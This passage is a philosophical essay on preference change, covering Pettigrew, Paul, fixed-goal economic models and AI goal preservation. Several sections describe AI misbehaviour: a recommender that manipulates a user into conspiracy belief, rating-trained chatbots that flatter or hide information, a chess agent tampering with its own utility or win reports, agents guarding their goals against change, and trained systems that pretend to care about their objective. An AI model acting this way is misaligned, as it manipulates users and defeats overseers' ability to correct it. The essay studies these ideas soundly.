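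In Pettigrew's own answer, the "matching intervals" solution, a person compares how much an outcome has risen or fallen in her estimation with a gap between two outcomes. Suppose that before the birth the woman valued a glamorous job abroad, without children, at 9. Afterwards she judges that life with a child has risen by as much as the gap she used to see between it and that job. That gap was 9 − 2 = 7, so life with a child is now worth 2 + 7 = 9. She also judges that her old childless life has fallen by as much as the gap she used to see between it and parenthood, which was 6 − 2 = 4, so it is now worth 6 − 4 = 2. These two values fix the zero and the unit of the parent's scale, so the correct figure for life with a child is 9 rather than 4.5.

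Pettigrew considers this reasonable to ask of people, because they only have to compare differences, not say how intense a desire is in absolute terms. But a parent looking back is best placed to make the comparison, and the woman needs the answer beforehand. She could ask parents who resemble her, but a mother who has forgotten how little she once wanted a child will underestimate how much her values have changed.

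Briggs takes a different approach, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as inspired by prudence. It favours the preferences a person actually has at some time in her life over those she would have had if things had gone differently, but it doesn't favour her present preferences over her future ones. If the woman is going to become a parent, this gives her a reason to take the preferences she will have as a parent seriously. It is less clear how the approach helps her decide whether to become one, because her choice determines which preferences will be actual. If she remains childless, her present and later preferences will both support that choice, but if she has the child, her later preferences will support having had it, perhaps strongly enough to outweigh her earlier ones.

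### Is a future self another person?

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul raised two objections to Pettigrew's account in 2022. The first is that comparisons between selves may not be meaningful, a doubt that draws support from research on how disabled people judge their own welfare. The second is that Pettigrew treats a person's future self as a third party, when a transformative choice is difficult precisely because the person will become that self.

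In a blog post written two years after the book, Pettigrew says that a person making these decisions should think of themselves as "a corporate entity" made up of selves with different values. This invites the objection that a fair settlement between selves leaves out the question of which self to become. A woman wondering whether to become a mother would find it odd to be told to be fair to the mother she might become, because she wants to know whether to be that person.

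A defender could reply that the comparison with a group is only a way to justify the arithmetic, and that the woman may care about her later self as intimately as she likes. This answers part of the objection, but the comparison has another flaw. The members of an ordinary group exist before it makes a decision, whereas the mother will exist only if the woman decides to become one. The mother's enthusiasm for her own life then counts in favour of creating her.

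This is harmless if we already think the change is good. But everyone in Paul's lobotomy example is also happy afterwards, and a person considering the operation could assign her contented later self a utility of 9. If she shouldn't have the operation, she must give that self very little weight. Pettigrew's formula allows this, but her reason for it must come from elsewhere, for instance that the operation would damage her ability to judge.

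The same question arises when somebody else brings about the change. A "nudge" is a way of presenting options that steers people toward one of them without forbidding the rest. By one test, a nudge is legitimate if the person nudged approves of it. Paul and Sunstein pointed out in 2019 that she may approve only because the nudge led to an experience that changed her values. Pettigrew has since used the idea of aggregating selves to look for a better test.

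### Serving someone whose preferences can change

Designers of AI systems face this problem whenever a system is supposed to satisfy its users' preferences and can also change them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) adapts the Markov decision process, a standard model of sequential decisions. In the standard version, the system takes an action in the current state of the world, the world moves to a new state with some probability, and a single reward function scores the step. The system looks for the policy (a rule for choosing actions) with the highest expected total reward.

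Carroll and colleagues add the user's "cognitive state", which includes her preferences, beliefs, moods and anything else that affects her evaluations. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, and the system's actions can move the user from one state to another. The same step may therefore get different scores, depending on which cognitive state's reward function is used. They call a situation "normatively ambiguous" if no policy is best by all the reward functions she could come to have.

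In the paper's main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob hates this at first and scores the first showing at −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then scores each further showing at 100. After three showings the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. A system that maximizes the sum of the scores Bob gives at the time of each showing will therefore convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

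Scoring everything by Bob's initial preferences would prevent this, but only if he starts out disliking conspiracy theories. If he already believes in them and later begins to have doubts, the system will try to draw him back in. This standard can also lead a system to change a person's preferences. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it won't make him happy. A system that serves this ambition will encourage him to write, and once he is a poet he will hate being one. So an agent that judges everything by present ends may still have good reason to change them.

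Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards in all.

| Standard | Whose evaluation counts | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The user's at each moment | The system may change her into someone easier to please |
| Final | The user's at the end | Her wishes before the change count for nothing |
| Initial | The user's at the start | She may get stuck with old preferences, or be miserable later |
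| Natural shifts | Those she would have had without the system | The system can't aim to improve on how she would have developed anyway |
| Constrained real-time | The user's at each moment, but the system must not alter how her preferences develop | Often the system can do nothing |
| Myopic | The user's at each moment, looking one step ahead | The system may offer clickbait, and can't plan |
| Privileged | One version of the user that the designers consider correct | The designers have to pick it |
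| Unambiguous desirability | Every version of the user she could become | Often the system can do nothing |

They liken the final standard to the usual way of training chatbots on people's ratings, since people rate an answer after reading it. A chatbot trained this way can get high ratings by flattering people or hiding information from them.

Optimizing over a longer period doesn't reliably help. A recommender system that optimizes only for the next click will recommend clickbait, whereas one that optimizes over a longer period can account for the trust it loses by doing so. But a longer period also gives the system time to benefit from changing people, as it does with Bob.

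A policy is unambiguously desirable if every version of the user that could come about would rate it at least as highly as having the system do nothing. Among these policies, Carroll and colleagues propose choosing one that can't be improved for one version of the user without making it worse for another. Such a system may still change people, but only in ways that both their old and new selves accept.

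This is a demanding test. Suppose that the student from the first section is about to enrol in programming, although she would come to prefer music if she took the music class. An adviser who talked her into music would fail the test, because her present self prefers programming. If she had instead been about to take the music class, an adviser who talked her out of it would also fail, because the music lover she would have become would object. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the test favours inaction, and that it can be hard to say what "doing nothing" would mean for a real system.

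Their framework also allows a weighted average like Pettigrew's, but that would be a risky goal to give a persuasive system. By giving her present self half the weight, the woman who valued life with a child at 2 could still decide against having one when her later self would value it at 9. But if a system could make her later self value it at 90, the average would favour having the child even with 95 per cent of the weight on her present self, since 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 90 = 6.4. Averaging is reasonable when a person is predicting how she will change, but if a system can choose the change, averaging rewards it for making her later self value the outcome as highly as possible.

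Carroll and colleagues conclude that there may be no single correct standard. The standards conflict even under their assumption that the designers know all of the user's possible preferences and how each action would affect them, so better data about users would not resolve the conflict. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people often manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of changing selves.

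### What the numbers leave out

The same mathematics can describe changes that we would judge very differently, as Carroll and colleagues themselves point out. If the system showed Bob string quartets instead of conspiracy theories, and he hated the first one but loved the rest, every number in the model could stay the same, yet many people would think the system had done him a favour.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, respond by focusing on how a system affects the development of people's preferences rather than on which preferences it should satisfy. They distinguish short-term wants, practical goals, long-term commitments and abstract values, all of which can change through interaction with a system. They want these changes to be coherent, grounded in knowledge, protected from manipulation and endorsed by the person on reflection. They also want the changes to leave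 the person with more power to act.

These conditions come closer to distinguishing the two versions of Bob. Reflective endorsement isn't enough alone, since a convinced conspiracy theorist may reflect at length and endorse what he has become. The requirement that a change be grounded in knowledge is more promising, because Bob's new beliefs are false. It is harder to apply to the quartets, because to say that he came to love them by learning something, we would need to decide whether enjoying music can be a way of finding out what it is worth, as Millgram and Burnyeat would suggest.

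Neither Pettigrew nor Carroll and colleagues try to settle that. In the woman's calculation, the 9 is an input. She can use Pettigrew's method to weigh it, but the method doesn't explain how she would come to value her child so highly, or whether she would value the child for its own sake or as a means to a fulfilling life. The model of Carroll and colleagues assigns a probability to each cognitive state the user might be in after an action, and it would work the same way whether she reached that state through argument, practice or a head injury.

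The omission matters most for a person who is trying to change. Giang, another of Pettigrew's characters, values seriousness in everything and thinks joking with friends is a waste of time. But he would like to care a little more about frivolity, as his friend Gail does, and he expects to if they spend more time together. Carroll and colleagues note that their model cannot directly express this wish, because its reward functions do not evaluate changes from one reward function to another. Pettigrew can assign utilities to Giang as he is and as he will be, and weigh them. But those utilities could be the same whether Giang learned from Gail what is good about joking or just picked up the habit, as people pick up an accent.

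## Formal models that explain new ends by a fixed goal

Pettigrew, like Carroll and colleagues, lets a person's values change and asks how she should choose given that change. Another approach is to deny that her deepest values change. Jane would then have the same final goal throughout her life, and the music class would only give her a new way to achieve it. Dietrich and List (2011) observe that standard models of rational choice already leave no room for genuine changes of preference, because they hold a rational agent's fundamental preferences fixed.

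### The music class and the pottery class

Suppose that Jane's only final end is enjoyment. The money, effort and boredom that a music class involves have a total value of −2 for her, and the class has a 30 per cent chance of leading to an enjoyment worth 10. Its expected value is 0.3 × 10 − 2 = 1. Staying at home is worth 0, so she should enrol. If the class succeeds, she will spend her evenings listening to Schubert and look just like someone with a new final end, though she will still be pursuing enjoyment.

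Suppose the college also offers a pottery class with the same cost and the same chance of equally great enjoyment. It is also worth 1, so Jane should be indifferent between the two classes, and a small discount on pottery should make her choose it. But Jane wants to love music. If the music class were full, she might try pottery as a second choice.

Changing Jane's probabilities can break the tie. Perhaps she once heard a concert that absorbed her, so she thinks she has a 40 per cent chance of success with music. The music class is then worth 2, and she needs no special attachment to music to prefer it. But if a reliable friend convinced her that her chance with pottery was 50 per cent, pottery would be worth 3 and she should switch. If she did, she would be choosing between means to an end she already has, which Callard would call self-cultivation rather than aspiration.

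If Jane would still choose music, a defender of the fixed goal has to give music a special weight. The music class scores 0.4 × 15 − 2 = 4 and beats pottery if loving music is worth 15 to her and loving pottery only 10. The model now matches her choice, but the extra 5 points stand for caring about music in particular, so she already has in September the end she was supposed to acquire.

We can ask of any such model whether it fits what Jane does, including her refusal of substitutes, whether it gives the reason she acts on, and whether it implies what would count as her getting it wrong, for example by coming to love something worthless.

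### Constant tastes and growing skill

The most ambitious fixed-goal model is in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, by the Chicago economists Stigler and Becker (1977). They propose that tastes are stable over time and much the same in everyone, so when people's behaviour changes, economists should look for a change in prices or incomes.

They can say this about music because they separate what people buy from what people want. A listener combines concert tickets, time and skill to produce a "commodity", music appreciation, and only commodities appear in her utility function. In the simplest version this function is U(M, Z), where M is music appreciation and Z is everything else. The function never changes, but as she listens she builds up "consumption capital", the training and experience that determine how much appreciation she gets from an hour of listening.

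Suppose an hour of Jane's time is worth £8. As a beginner she gets one unit of appreciation from an hour's listening, so a unit costs her £8. A year later she gets four units an hour, so a unit costs £2, and she consumes more because it is cheaper. However, the beginner's price is actually lower than £8, because listening today also builds skill that will save her time later. If that saving is worth £3, the first unit costs £5.

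It follows that young people have more reason than old people to invest in learning to appreciate music, because they have more years to use the skill. Stigler and Becker give the same explanation for why the young adapt faster when a society changes. Jane's appreciation can also grow while her listening time shrinks. If the fall in price from £8 to £2 leads her to consume three units a day instead of one, she needs only 45 minutes instead of an hour. If she consumes six units, she needs an hour and a half. So music is more likely to take up a growing amount of people's time if their demand responds strongly to price. Heroin use runs down the capital, so each dose makes later euphoria more expensive. An addict whose demand hardly responds to price therefore takes more heroin over time but gets less euphoria.

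There is some evidence that appreciation works like a skill. *Demand* (2011), a handbook chapter on the arts, cites an Italian survey in which people who took part in musical activities listened to all kinds of music, while non-musicians kept to popular music. But this could also be because people with wide tastes are more likely to take part in musical activities.

Stigler and Becker admit that they cannot prove directly that tastes are constant. They think we should choose between assumptions by how much each helps to explain, and they complain that changing tastes provide "endless degrees of freedom". In their view, an economist who attributes new behavior to a change in tastes has stopped looking for an explanation.

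Stigler and Becker's (1977) model describes Jane in September rather well: she would like to appreciate music, but finds learning to do so very boring. However, the model puts music appreciation in her utility function before she has heard any music, along with pottery, philosophy and anything else she might ever come to care about. And if everybody has the same tastes, something else must explain why she chose music. Stigler and Becker said they would welcome an explanation of why some people become addicted to alcohol and others to Mozart. In *Accounting for Tastes*, Becker (1996) adds a stock of "social capital", which comes from other people's influence. Perhaps Jane's friends go to concerts. That is a good explanation, and many passions begin that way, but it has to be worked out case by case.

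Parents are harder to explain this way. Stigler and Becker list close contact with certain people among the things that others call addictive, so presumably, on their account, a mother becomes better at enjoying her child's company. But the mother in Allport's example stood by her criminal son when he brought her only debts and blame. To explain her behavior, an economist would have to add another commodity, such as loyalty, and adding commodities also allows endless degrees of freedom.

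The model also allows Jane few ways to be wrong about music. She can waste time or misjudge how quickly she will learn. Stigler and Becker do call some addictions "harmful", but they mean only that these reduce consumption capital, and they say explicitly that a harmful addiction need not be unwise. The word therefore doesn't help us distinguish Jane from a woman who works at loving being thin.

### Which changes can information explain?

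In *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change*, Bradley (2009) asks how much we can explain while holding tastes fixed. In his most restrictive model, only the agent's information changes, as when Jane hears that the class has an excellent teacher. A second model also lets her prior beliefs change, so she might stop thinking that a bored beginner must have no ear for music. The third also lets her fundamental desires change, so that she can simply come to care about music, which Becker's thesis doesn't allow.

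Bradley doubts that economists gain much by keeping tastes constant. They may have to assume changes in belief that are just as ad hoc as the changes in taste they replace, and the evidence may constrain them no better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar difficulty, that the components of the process by which people turn goods into what they really want are very hard to determine. If we can't measure Jane's music capital separately, we can always suppose that it grew by whatever amount explains her listening.

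In *Where do preferences come from?*, Dietrich and List (2010) accept that a theorist could recast every change of preference as a change of information by describing the options in enough detail. But the agent would then need beliefs and preferences about a vastly larger set of possibilities, which is psychologically implausible. In their own model, preferences depend on which properties of the options motivate the agent, and new properties can start to matter. For example, the way a composer takes a small tune apart was already a property of the music in September, but it didn't motivate Jane until the spring.

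Letting desires change does not explain Jane's new love either. In *An AGM Approach to Revising Preferences* (Haret and Wallner 2021), an agent receives a new preference that she must accept and adjusts the rest to fit. Suppose Jane ranks programming above pottery and pottery above music, and then comes to prefer music to programming. Keeping both of her old comparisons would make her preferences circular. If she holds more firmly to programming over pottery, her new ranking is music, programming, pottery. If she holds more firmly to pottery over music, it is pottery, music, programming. Haret and Wallner show how to make such adjustments coherently, but deliberately leave open where the new preference came from. In *The kinematics of belief and desire*, Bradley (2007) treats changing one's preferences as a matter of judgement, not as something that fixed desires and new information produce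 mechanically. That seems closer to Jane's case, but it doesn't explain what her judgement is based on.

### Finding out what she likes

Perhaps Jane's utility function is fixed but she doesn't know what it is. Richard Cyert and Morris DeGroot developed this idea in the 1970s under the name "adaptive utility". *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) describes it as a model in which a person treats her own values as an unknown quantity and learns about them by Bayesian updating, the standard method of revising probabilities on new evidence.

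Suppose music would be worth either 10 or nothing to Jane, and she thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that it would be worth 10. Before enrolling, she goes to a concert. The concert has an 80 per cent chance of absorbing her if music would be worth 10 to her, and a 20 per cent chance if it would be worth nothing.

- If it absorbs her, the probability that music is for her rises to 0.24 ÷ (0.24 + 0.14), or about 63 per cent. A class that costs 2 is then worth about 4.3.
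- If it bores her, the probability falls to 0.06 ÷ (0.06 + 0.56), or about 10 per cent. The class is then worth about −1, and she should stay at home.

The model can also explain why she might carry on through weeks of boredom. If nearly everybody finds the first symphonies they hear boring, including people who later become devoted to music, her boredom is almost no evidence about whether she will come to love it. Economists of the arts have a related theory, which *Demand* calls "learning by consuming".

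If Jane doesn't know how much music is worth to her, she can be wrong about it. She might drop the class when music would have been worth 10 to her, or spend years on it when it never would be. Music bores her in September, so if it is already worth 10 to her then, this is presumably because she would enjoy it after enough training. By that standard, the ticking of a clock is already worth 10 to anyone whom a hypnotist could get to adore it. Most of us would say that the hypnotist created the taste rather than revealed it, yet the calculation is the same in both cases.

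Comparing teachers might help distinguish discovering a taste from creating one. If teachers with different methods tended to win over the same students, those students probably had a taste to discover. If a student's taste depended mostly on which teacher she had, the teaching created much of it. The mere exposure effect suggests that at least a small part of what people like is created.

### Working out what one already values

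London and Mohseni's own theorem concerns someone who has not thought her values through. They start from an ideal agent who assigns a utility to every possibility, however finely described. A real person has only a coarse version of these utilities, which she can refine. The ideal agent's utilities could serve as her fixed goal.

Suppose Jane values taking up music at 1. On reflection, she might notice that this could mean learning an instrument or learning to listen, which she has never considered separately. She thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that both are worth 1 to her, and a 50 per cent chance that one is worth 4 and the other −2. If she starts without reflecting and is equally likely to do either, her expected value is 1. If she reflects first, she can pick the better option, and her expected value is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 2.5.

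London and Mohseni prove that reflecting first always has a higher expected value if three conditions hold. Reflection must not itself lose the agent any value, and she must think it possible that the versions will differ in value. Her present valuation must also equal the average of the valuations she expects to have after reflecting, a condition they call the refinement reflection principle. When reflection does lose her some value, and each round gains her less than the one before, she should continue until the next round would gain her no more than it loses. If successive rounds would gain her 1.5, 0.6 and 0.2 and each would lose her 0.5, she should stop after two, with a net gain of 1.1.

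Reflection can also sometimes dissolve a dilemma. Sartre's student might realize that fighting for France could include working for the Resistance near his mother's home. If that served France just as well as going to England, and comforted his mother at least as much as staying idle, he would not have to decide how much each mattered. London and Mohseni show that an agent who can't rule out such an option has some chance of finding one.

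This account suits the retired man who wanted to be useful and had to work out how. London and Mohseni distinguish it from transformative experience because it concerns commitments a person already endorses. Their reflection principle is also hard to extend to Jane. It rules out expecting, on average, to value something more after reflection than one does now. If it applied to all changes of taste and Jane was sure she would value music at 9 after the class, she would have to value it at 9 already. That is sensible if the class will show her something she has been missing. But the same rule would require the happily child-free woman in Paul's talk to value motherhood today as she would after having a child, and whether she should is what she wants to know.

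### Living well

A goal can also stay fixed by being very general. Suppose Jane's final end is to live well or, as Schmidtz suggests, to find things to live for. Her utility function ranks whole lives by how good they are for her, and only her estimate of what music adds to a life changes, from 1 in September to 9 by June.

The goal of living well gives a person no more reason to choose music than pottery, unless she has evidence that music will add more to her life. The goal must also be specific enough for us to say when she has gone wrong. If living well only means getting whatever she comes to want, a woman who learns to love being thin also counts as living well.

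But once we specify the fixed goal, the model no longer fits some people, such as the mothers in Donath's study who regretted having children they loved. A mother whose only final end was her own good life should regard that love as a serious mistake and be willing to lose it. A defender might build love into the goal, so that living well includes loving whatever children one has. A woman could have had that goal before she had any children. But it doesn't explain why a mother favours her own child over others she might have had.

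In a more demanding version, some things really are worth caring about, and a person's values are her best estimates of what those things are. Jane could then learn that music is valuable, while the dieter would be mistaken about thinness. This version gives the clearest account of error, but we can't use it, or Callard's view of aspiration as learning, to determine which things are worth caring about.

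### Putting dates in the utility function

The remaining way to keep a utility function constant is to let the values it assigns depend on the date. Jane has one function for her whole life, which adds up the values of what she does on each date. It gives listening to Schubert a value of 1 in September and 9 in June, and programming a value of 5 in September and 2 in June. By June she prefers Schubert to programming, but her function is the same as it was in September.

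A function of this kind can fit anybody. Given any record of what a person did each day, we can assign a value of 1 to each activity on the day she did it and 0 to everything else, and her life will have maximized her utility. If Jane loves music in June, abandons it in July to collect beer mats and returns to it in August, we can build a function that fits, and we could have done the same if she had hated music all along. Nobody could have filled in the values for June without already knowing how she would change, so the values can't explain why she changed. She also can't ever get anything wrong, because whatever she does is, by construction, the best thing she could have done.

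Dating the entries is harmless if a rule generates them. Someone who gives soup a high value in January and a low one in July probably likes to be warm, so we can predict that she will want soup on a cold day in May. Her liking for warmth then explains what she eats, and we could leave out the dates. For Jane, the rule might be that enjoyment grows with skill, as Stigler and Becker propose. We could test that rule by using it to predict what she will listen to next year.

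| What stays fixed | Does it fit what Jane does? | Does it give her reason? | What would be a mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tastes for commodities such as music appreciation | Largely, though her choice of music needs a separate explanation | Only if she wanted to appreciate music from the start | Wasting time or money |
| An unknown utility that she learns | Yes, if her evidence favours music | Partly, since she does want to find out | Misjudging what she would come to enjoy |
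| A complete set of values that she works out | Only when she is choosing between versions of something she already values | Yes, in those cases | Acting before thinking |
| Living well | Yes, but it would fit pottery equally well | Only in very general terms | Depends on what living well is |
| Utilities with dates | Always | No | Nothing |

### The best case for a fixed goal

A model can be useful without describing anyone's reasons. An economist who wants to predict how many students will take up music next year may not need to know why any of them would choose it, or even which of them will, as long as the total is right. Stigler and Becker ask us to judge their assumption by results like these, and good forecasts would be a strong reason to use it.

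But some forecasts do depend on people's ends. If the college replaced the music class with an equally enjoyable pottery class, students who wanted enjoyment would stay and those who wanted music would ask for a refund. Advice depends on people's ends too. In *What to Do about Preference Change?*, Hargreaves Heap (2024) argues that changing preferences cause problems for prescription as well as explanation in economics, and that this has received very little attention. An adviser who assumed that a person's tastes never change could not help Ullmann-Margalit's man who feared becoming boring.

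A more interesting defence is that aspiration may just be learning about an unknown value. In terms of adaptive utility, Jane assigns some probability to music being worth a great deal, has only weak evidence so far, and is looking for more. Her vagueness about music is no objection, because people are often just as vague about their ordinary goals, as Katsafanas argued. The pottery class is also less of a problem than it seemed, because Jane has heard music that moved her but has never touched clay. If her evidence for both were equally good, she might really be indifferent between them in September. Similarly, many of Callard's philosophy students could probably have ended up in another subject.

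It is harder to believe that Jane would be indifferent in June. Suppose the class has succeeded, and music is now worth 10 to her. Someone she trusts offers her a painless treatment that would end her interest in music but give her enjoyment worth 11 from pottery. If enjoyment is still her only final end, she should accept. If she refuses even when the offer rises to 15 and then 20, she seems to care about music for its own sake. A defender of the fixed-goal model could add a large penalty for losing music, but to keep the goal constant, the penalty would also have to apply in September, when Jane would have been content with either class.

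## Would an agent with a fixed final goal allow it to change?

By June, Jane would refuse a treatment that replaced her love of music with a greater enjoyment of pottery. Some AI researchers expect advanced AI systems to protect their final goals in a similar way, whatever those goals are. Omohundro argued in *The basic AI drives* (2008) that almost all such systems would guard their utility functions against change. If rational agents behave like this, Jane's refusal in June makes sense, but it is puzzling that she enrolled in September to change what she cared about.

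### Quiet evenings

Suppose a woman's only final goal is to have as many quiet evenings as she can. She has 100 a year now and would have 40 with a child, so her goal requires her to remain childless. This is true even if she is certain that she would be happier than ever as a parent and would never miss the quiet, because she is not trying to maximize her happiness or her later approval of the choice.

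She would lose some of these evenings even if her goal stayed the same, because babies cry. Suppose she would lose 30 evenings a year to the crying, and the other 30 because she would stop caring about quiet and start inviting other families round. If she had a child, she would therefore have a reason to take a pill that kept her as fond of quiet as ever, because she would then have 70 quiet evenings a year instead of 40.

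Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, makes the general argument that an agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them later, so it has a reason now to prevent them from changing. He thinks this holds for almost any final goal, but not for instrumental goals, which an agent should revise whenever it learns something useful. The woman, for example, would give up earplugs if she found a cottage in the country.

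*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) explains why an agent's present goal has an advantage over alternatives. In its example, an agent that makes paperclips considers making thumbtacks instead. The agent needs a criterion for deciding which goal is better, and the one it already has is the number of paperclips. Switching to thumbtacks would produce fewer paperclips, so the agent would judge it the worse goal.

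### When changing the goal serves the goal

The same criterion can favour a change. Suppose the owner of a very quiet cottage can tell what people really care about, and will rent it only to someone who loves gardening for its own sake. If the woman came to love gardening as well as quiet, she would spend some evenings at noisy meetings of the gardening club but still have 140 quiet ones a year, so she should try to acquire the new end.

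Bostrom similarly suggests that an agent might come to value keeping promises for their own sake, and let others verify this, so that they will trust it. In *AGI-08 Talk*, a transcript published in 2009, Omohundro mentions an agent that comes to value revenge in order to deter attacks. Threats can also give an agent reason to change its goal. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) describes a paperclip maximizer that meets a more intelligent machine, which can read its goal and orders it to care about ecosystems instead. The maximizer should obey if obeying would lead to more paperclips than refusing.

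Even when keeping a goal would be useful, it may not be worth what the agent would have to give up. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, points out that being a billionaire would help with most things a person wants, but few people find it worthwhile to try to become one. Suppose the woman spends 12 quiet evenings a year at her sister's house, and could not have them anywhere else. There is a 10 per cent chance that her charming nephews will make her care less about quiet, in which case she would have 30 fewer quiet evenings a year. The expected loss is 3 evenings a year, which is less than the 12 she gains, so she should keep visiting.

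Gallow also asks what we could predict about a rational agent if its desires were chosen at random. It would still have some bias toward preserving them, as Bostrom expected, but it wouldn't be certain to do so. Gallow finds no such bias toward some other things on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources.

Bostrom discusses a person who decides to have a child and expects to love it for its own sake, though she does not particularly care about children now. He suggests that she may already have the final goal of becoming someone who cares about another person in this way, or that she may want the experiences and social role of a parent, which she cannot have without the change. In either case, she approves of the change because it serves her present goals. Jane could enrol in September for a similar reason if she already wants to be someone who loves music. But Callard would ask what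 value Jane sees in being such a person, and Bostrom's suggestion does not explain that.

### Three ways of judging the future

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out when the argument for goal preservation holds. In one of their models, with each action the agent does something in the world and chooses the utility function it will use at the next step. They compare three kinds of agent, which differ in how they evaluate the future.

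Suppose someone offers the woman a free treatment that would make her perfectly content with any evening, however noisy. If she took it, she would stop arranging quiet evenings and have only 20 quiet ones a year.

| Kind of agent | What she counts | Without the treatment | With the treatment | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Evenings that will satisfy her at the time | 100 | 365 | Accept |
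| Ignorant | Quiet evenings, assuming that she will go on arranging them | 100 | 100 | Either |
| Realistic | Quiet evenings, knowing that she will stop arranging them | 100 | 20 | Refuse |

The hedonistic agent does best by giving itself a utility function that awards the maximum score to everything. Everitt and colleagues imagine a hedonistic chess program that discovers a bug in its text interface. It can set its own utility to 1, whatever happens on the board, by typing a command instead of a move. A realistic chess program would not use the bug, because its later self would then have no reason to win. But it might still tamper with the software that reports who has won, which the theorem does not cover.

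To preserve its present goal, an agent must therefore meet two conditions, which *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* states informally. The agent must care only about maximizing its utility function, and it must be intelligent enough to predict that an action will alter that function.

Even a realistic agent need not keep exactly the same goal. Everitt and colleagues prove that any change it makes will leave its actual behaviour just as good by its original standard. The woman could come to love reading in silence instead of quiet itself, as long as she kept spending the same evenings at home. This change would be harmless by her present standard, but it would give her a new final goal.

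### The timing argument

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), a person is instrumentally rational insofar as she adopts suitable means to her ends.

Suppose the woman deliberately gives up her love of quiet on a Monday. Until then, she has done everything she should to get quiet evenings. From Tuesday on, she has far fewer quiet evenings but no longer wants them, so she is not neglecting the means to any goal she has. Southan and colleagues therefore think she is never instrumentally irrational. They do not predict that agents will abandon their goals, and they can accept that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it.

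The obvious objection is that she goes wrong on Monday, when she makes the decision. She still wants quiet evenings then, including next year's, and she can see that she is about to lose most of them. Similarly, someone who needs to catch a train at six in the morning makes her mistake when she goes to bed without setting an alarm, hours before she misses the train.

Southan and colleagues reply that a goal differs from an alarm clock. It is normally irrational for a person to give up something she will need to achieve her goal, but they make an exception for giving up the goal itself. The quiet evenings she goes without will fall after Monday, when having them will no longer be her goal.

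This reply is convincing for some goals. Suppose I plan to buy an ice cream on Saturday because I expect to want one. If I stop liking ice cream on Friday, I lose nothing, because my goal was to have one only if I still wanted it. But Parfit's young Russian wants the peasants to have the land whether or not he still cares about them. If he lets his ideals fade, the peasants will lose their farms, and he objects to that now. An agent like him cares about the whole future, as Everitt's realistic agent does, so the objection succeeds.

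The woman in the example also wants quiet evenings unconditionally, because we described her that way. Most real people who like quiet evenings want them only as long as they enjoy them. They can let the taste fade without acting against anything they now care about, which may be why a woman who would take a pill to preserve it seems so strange.

Even where the timing argument works, it shows only that an agent may change its goal, not that it has a reason to. Southan and colleagues distinguish "means-rationality", adopting suitable means, from "ends-rationality", choosing ends for reasons. Their argument concerns means-rationality. Jane needs a reason to work at loving music, and breaking no rule by doing so is not enough.

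### Why expect a fixed goal in the first place?

The argument for goal preservation starts with an agent that already judges everything by one goal. In 2022 the blogger nostalgebraist asked why we should expect an advanced AI to be built this way. Critics call such an agent a "wrapper-mind", because a single fixed goal is wrapped around all its other abilities and none of them can revise it. People plan and reason well in many areas of life without having such a goal, and they often welcome changes in the goals they do have.

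A person's goals can also mature as she learns more. A girl who loves ponies at eight may be a vet at thirty, and at fifty may care most about how diseases pass between species. An agent whose fixed final goal was the eight-year-old's would learn everything the fifty-year-old knows and still use it to get more ponies.

Defenders of the fixed-goal picture reply that goals may start out unstable but tend to become stable, because conflict between them is wasteful. A man with £200 to spare each week might want to save it for a house on weekdays and spend it on parties at weekends. He pays £20 to lock the money away and £30 to unlock it, which leaves £150. If he ends up saving that half the time and spending it the other half, savings and parties each get an average of £75 a week. With a permanent rule that splits the money equally, each would get £100. He should prefer the rule both on weekdays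 and at weekends, and once he adopts it he will behave as if he had a single unchanging goal.

Defenders add that agents with stable goals tend to have more influence, because they don't undo their own work. But the man has a reason to settle his conflict only because each side objects to what the other does. Jane in September does not object to her future love of music. Someone who likes how her goals are developing has no reason to stop the change, and she may waste very little by letting it continue.

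A later defence, *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds*, argues from how developers train AI systems. Training repeatedly adjusts a system so that it scores better by some measure. For a narrow task such as arithmetic, habits are enough and the system needs no goals. But if training includes varied and unfamiliar situations, any fixed set of habits will sometimes score poorly. A system that explicitly represents the measure and pursues it can work out what to do in each new case. Any other goal would sometimes lower its score, so training would gradually remove the others.

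In the discussion after the essay, a critic objects that a system can score well without caring about the measure. If it is clever enough to work out what the training rewards, it can pretend to care while pursuing something else, and training would reward it just the same. This shows that a trained system may have the wrong goal, but it doesn't show that the goal won't be fixed. The critic also denies that selecting for good scores must produce any particular kind of mind. Evolution selected our ancestors for having descendants, yet people use the resulting intelligence to plan careers, write symphonies and practise contraception.

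The essay accepts much of this objection. It claims only that training pushes systems towards a fixed goal, not that every intelligent being comes to have one, and it accepts that the process may stop halfway, as it did with humans.

### People and ideal agents

The debate conflates two questions: whether people have fixed goals, and whether an ideally rational agent would. People's goals change, which is good evidence that an intelligent being need not have a fixed goal, but not that changing goals is rational. People also misjudge probabilities, and we don't conclude that an ideal reasoner would. We also can't learn how people behave from an argument about a woman who wants only quiet evenings.

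Whether an ideal agent would let its goal change depends on what "ideal" means. If the ideal agent is the one that best achieves the goal it starts with, it will refuse any change that would set that goal back, as Everitt's realistic agent does. Everitt and colleagues measure performance by the original utility function, so they admit it is "nearly tautological" that realistic agents perform well. If they had measured it by how satisfied the agent was at each moment, the hedonistic agent would have performed best.

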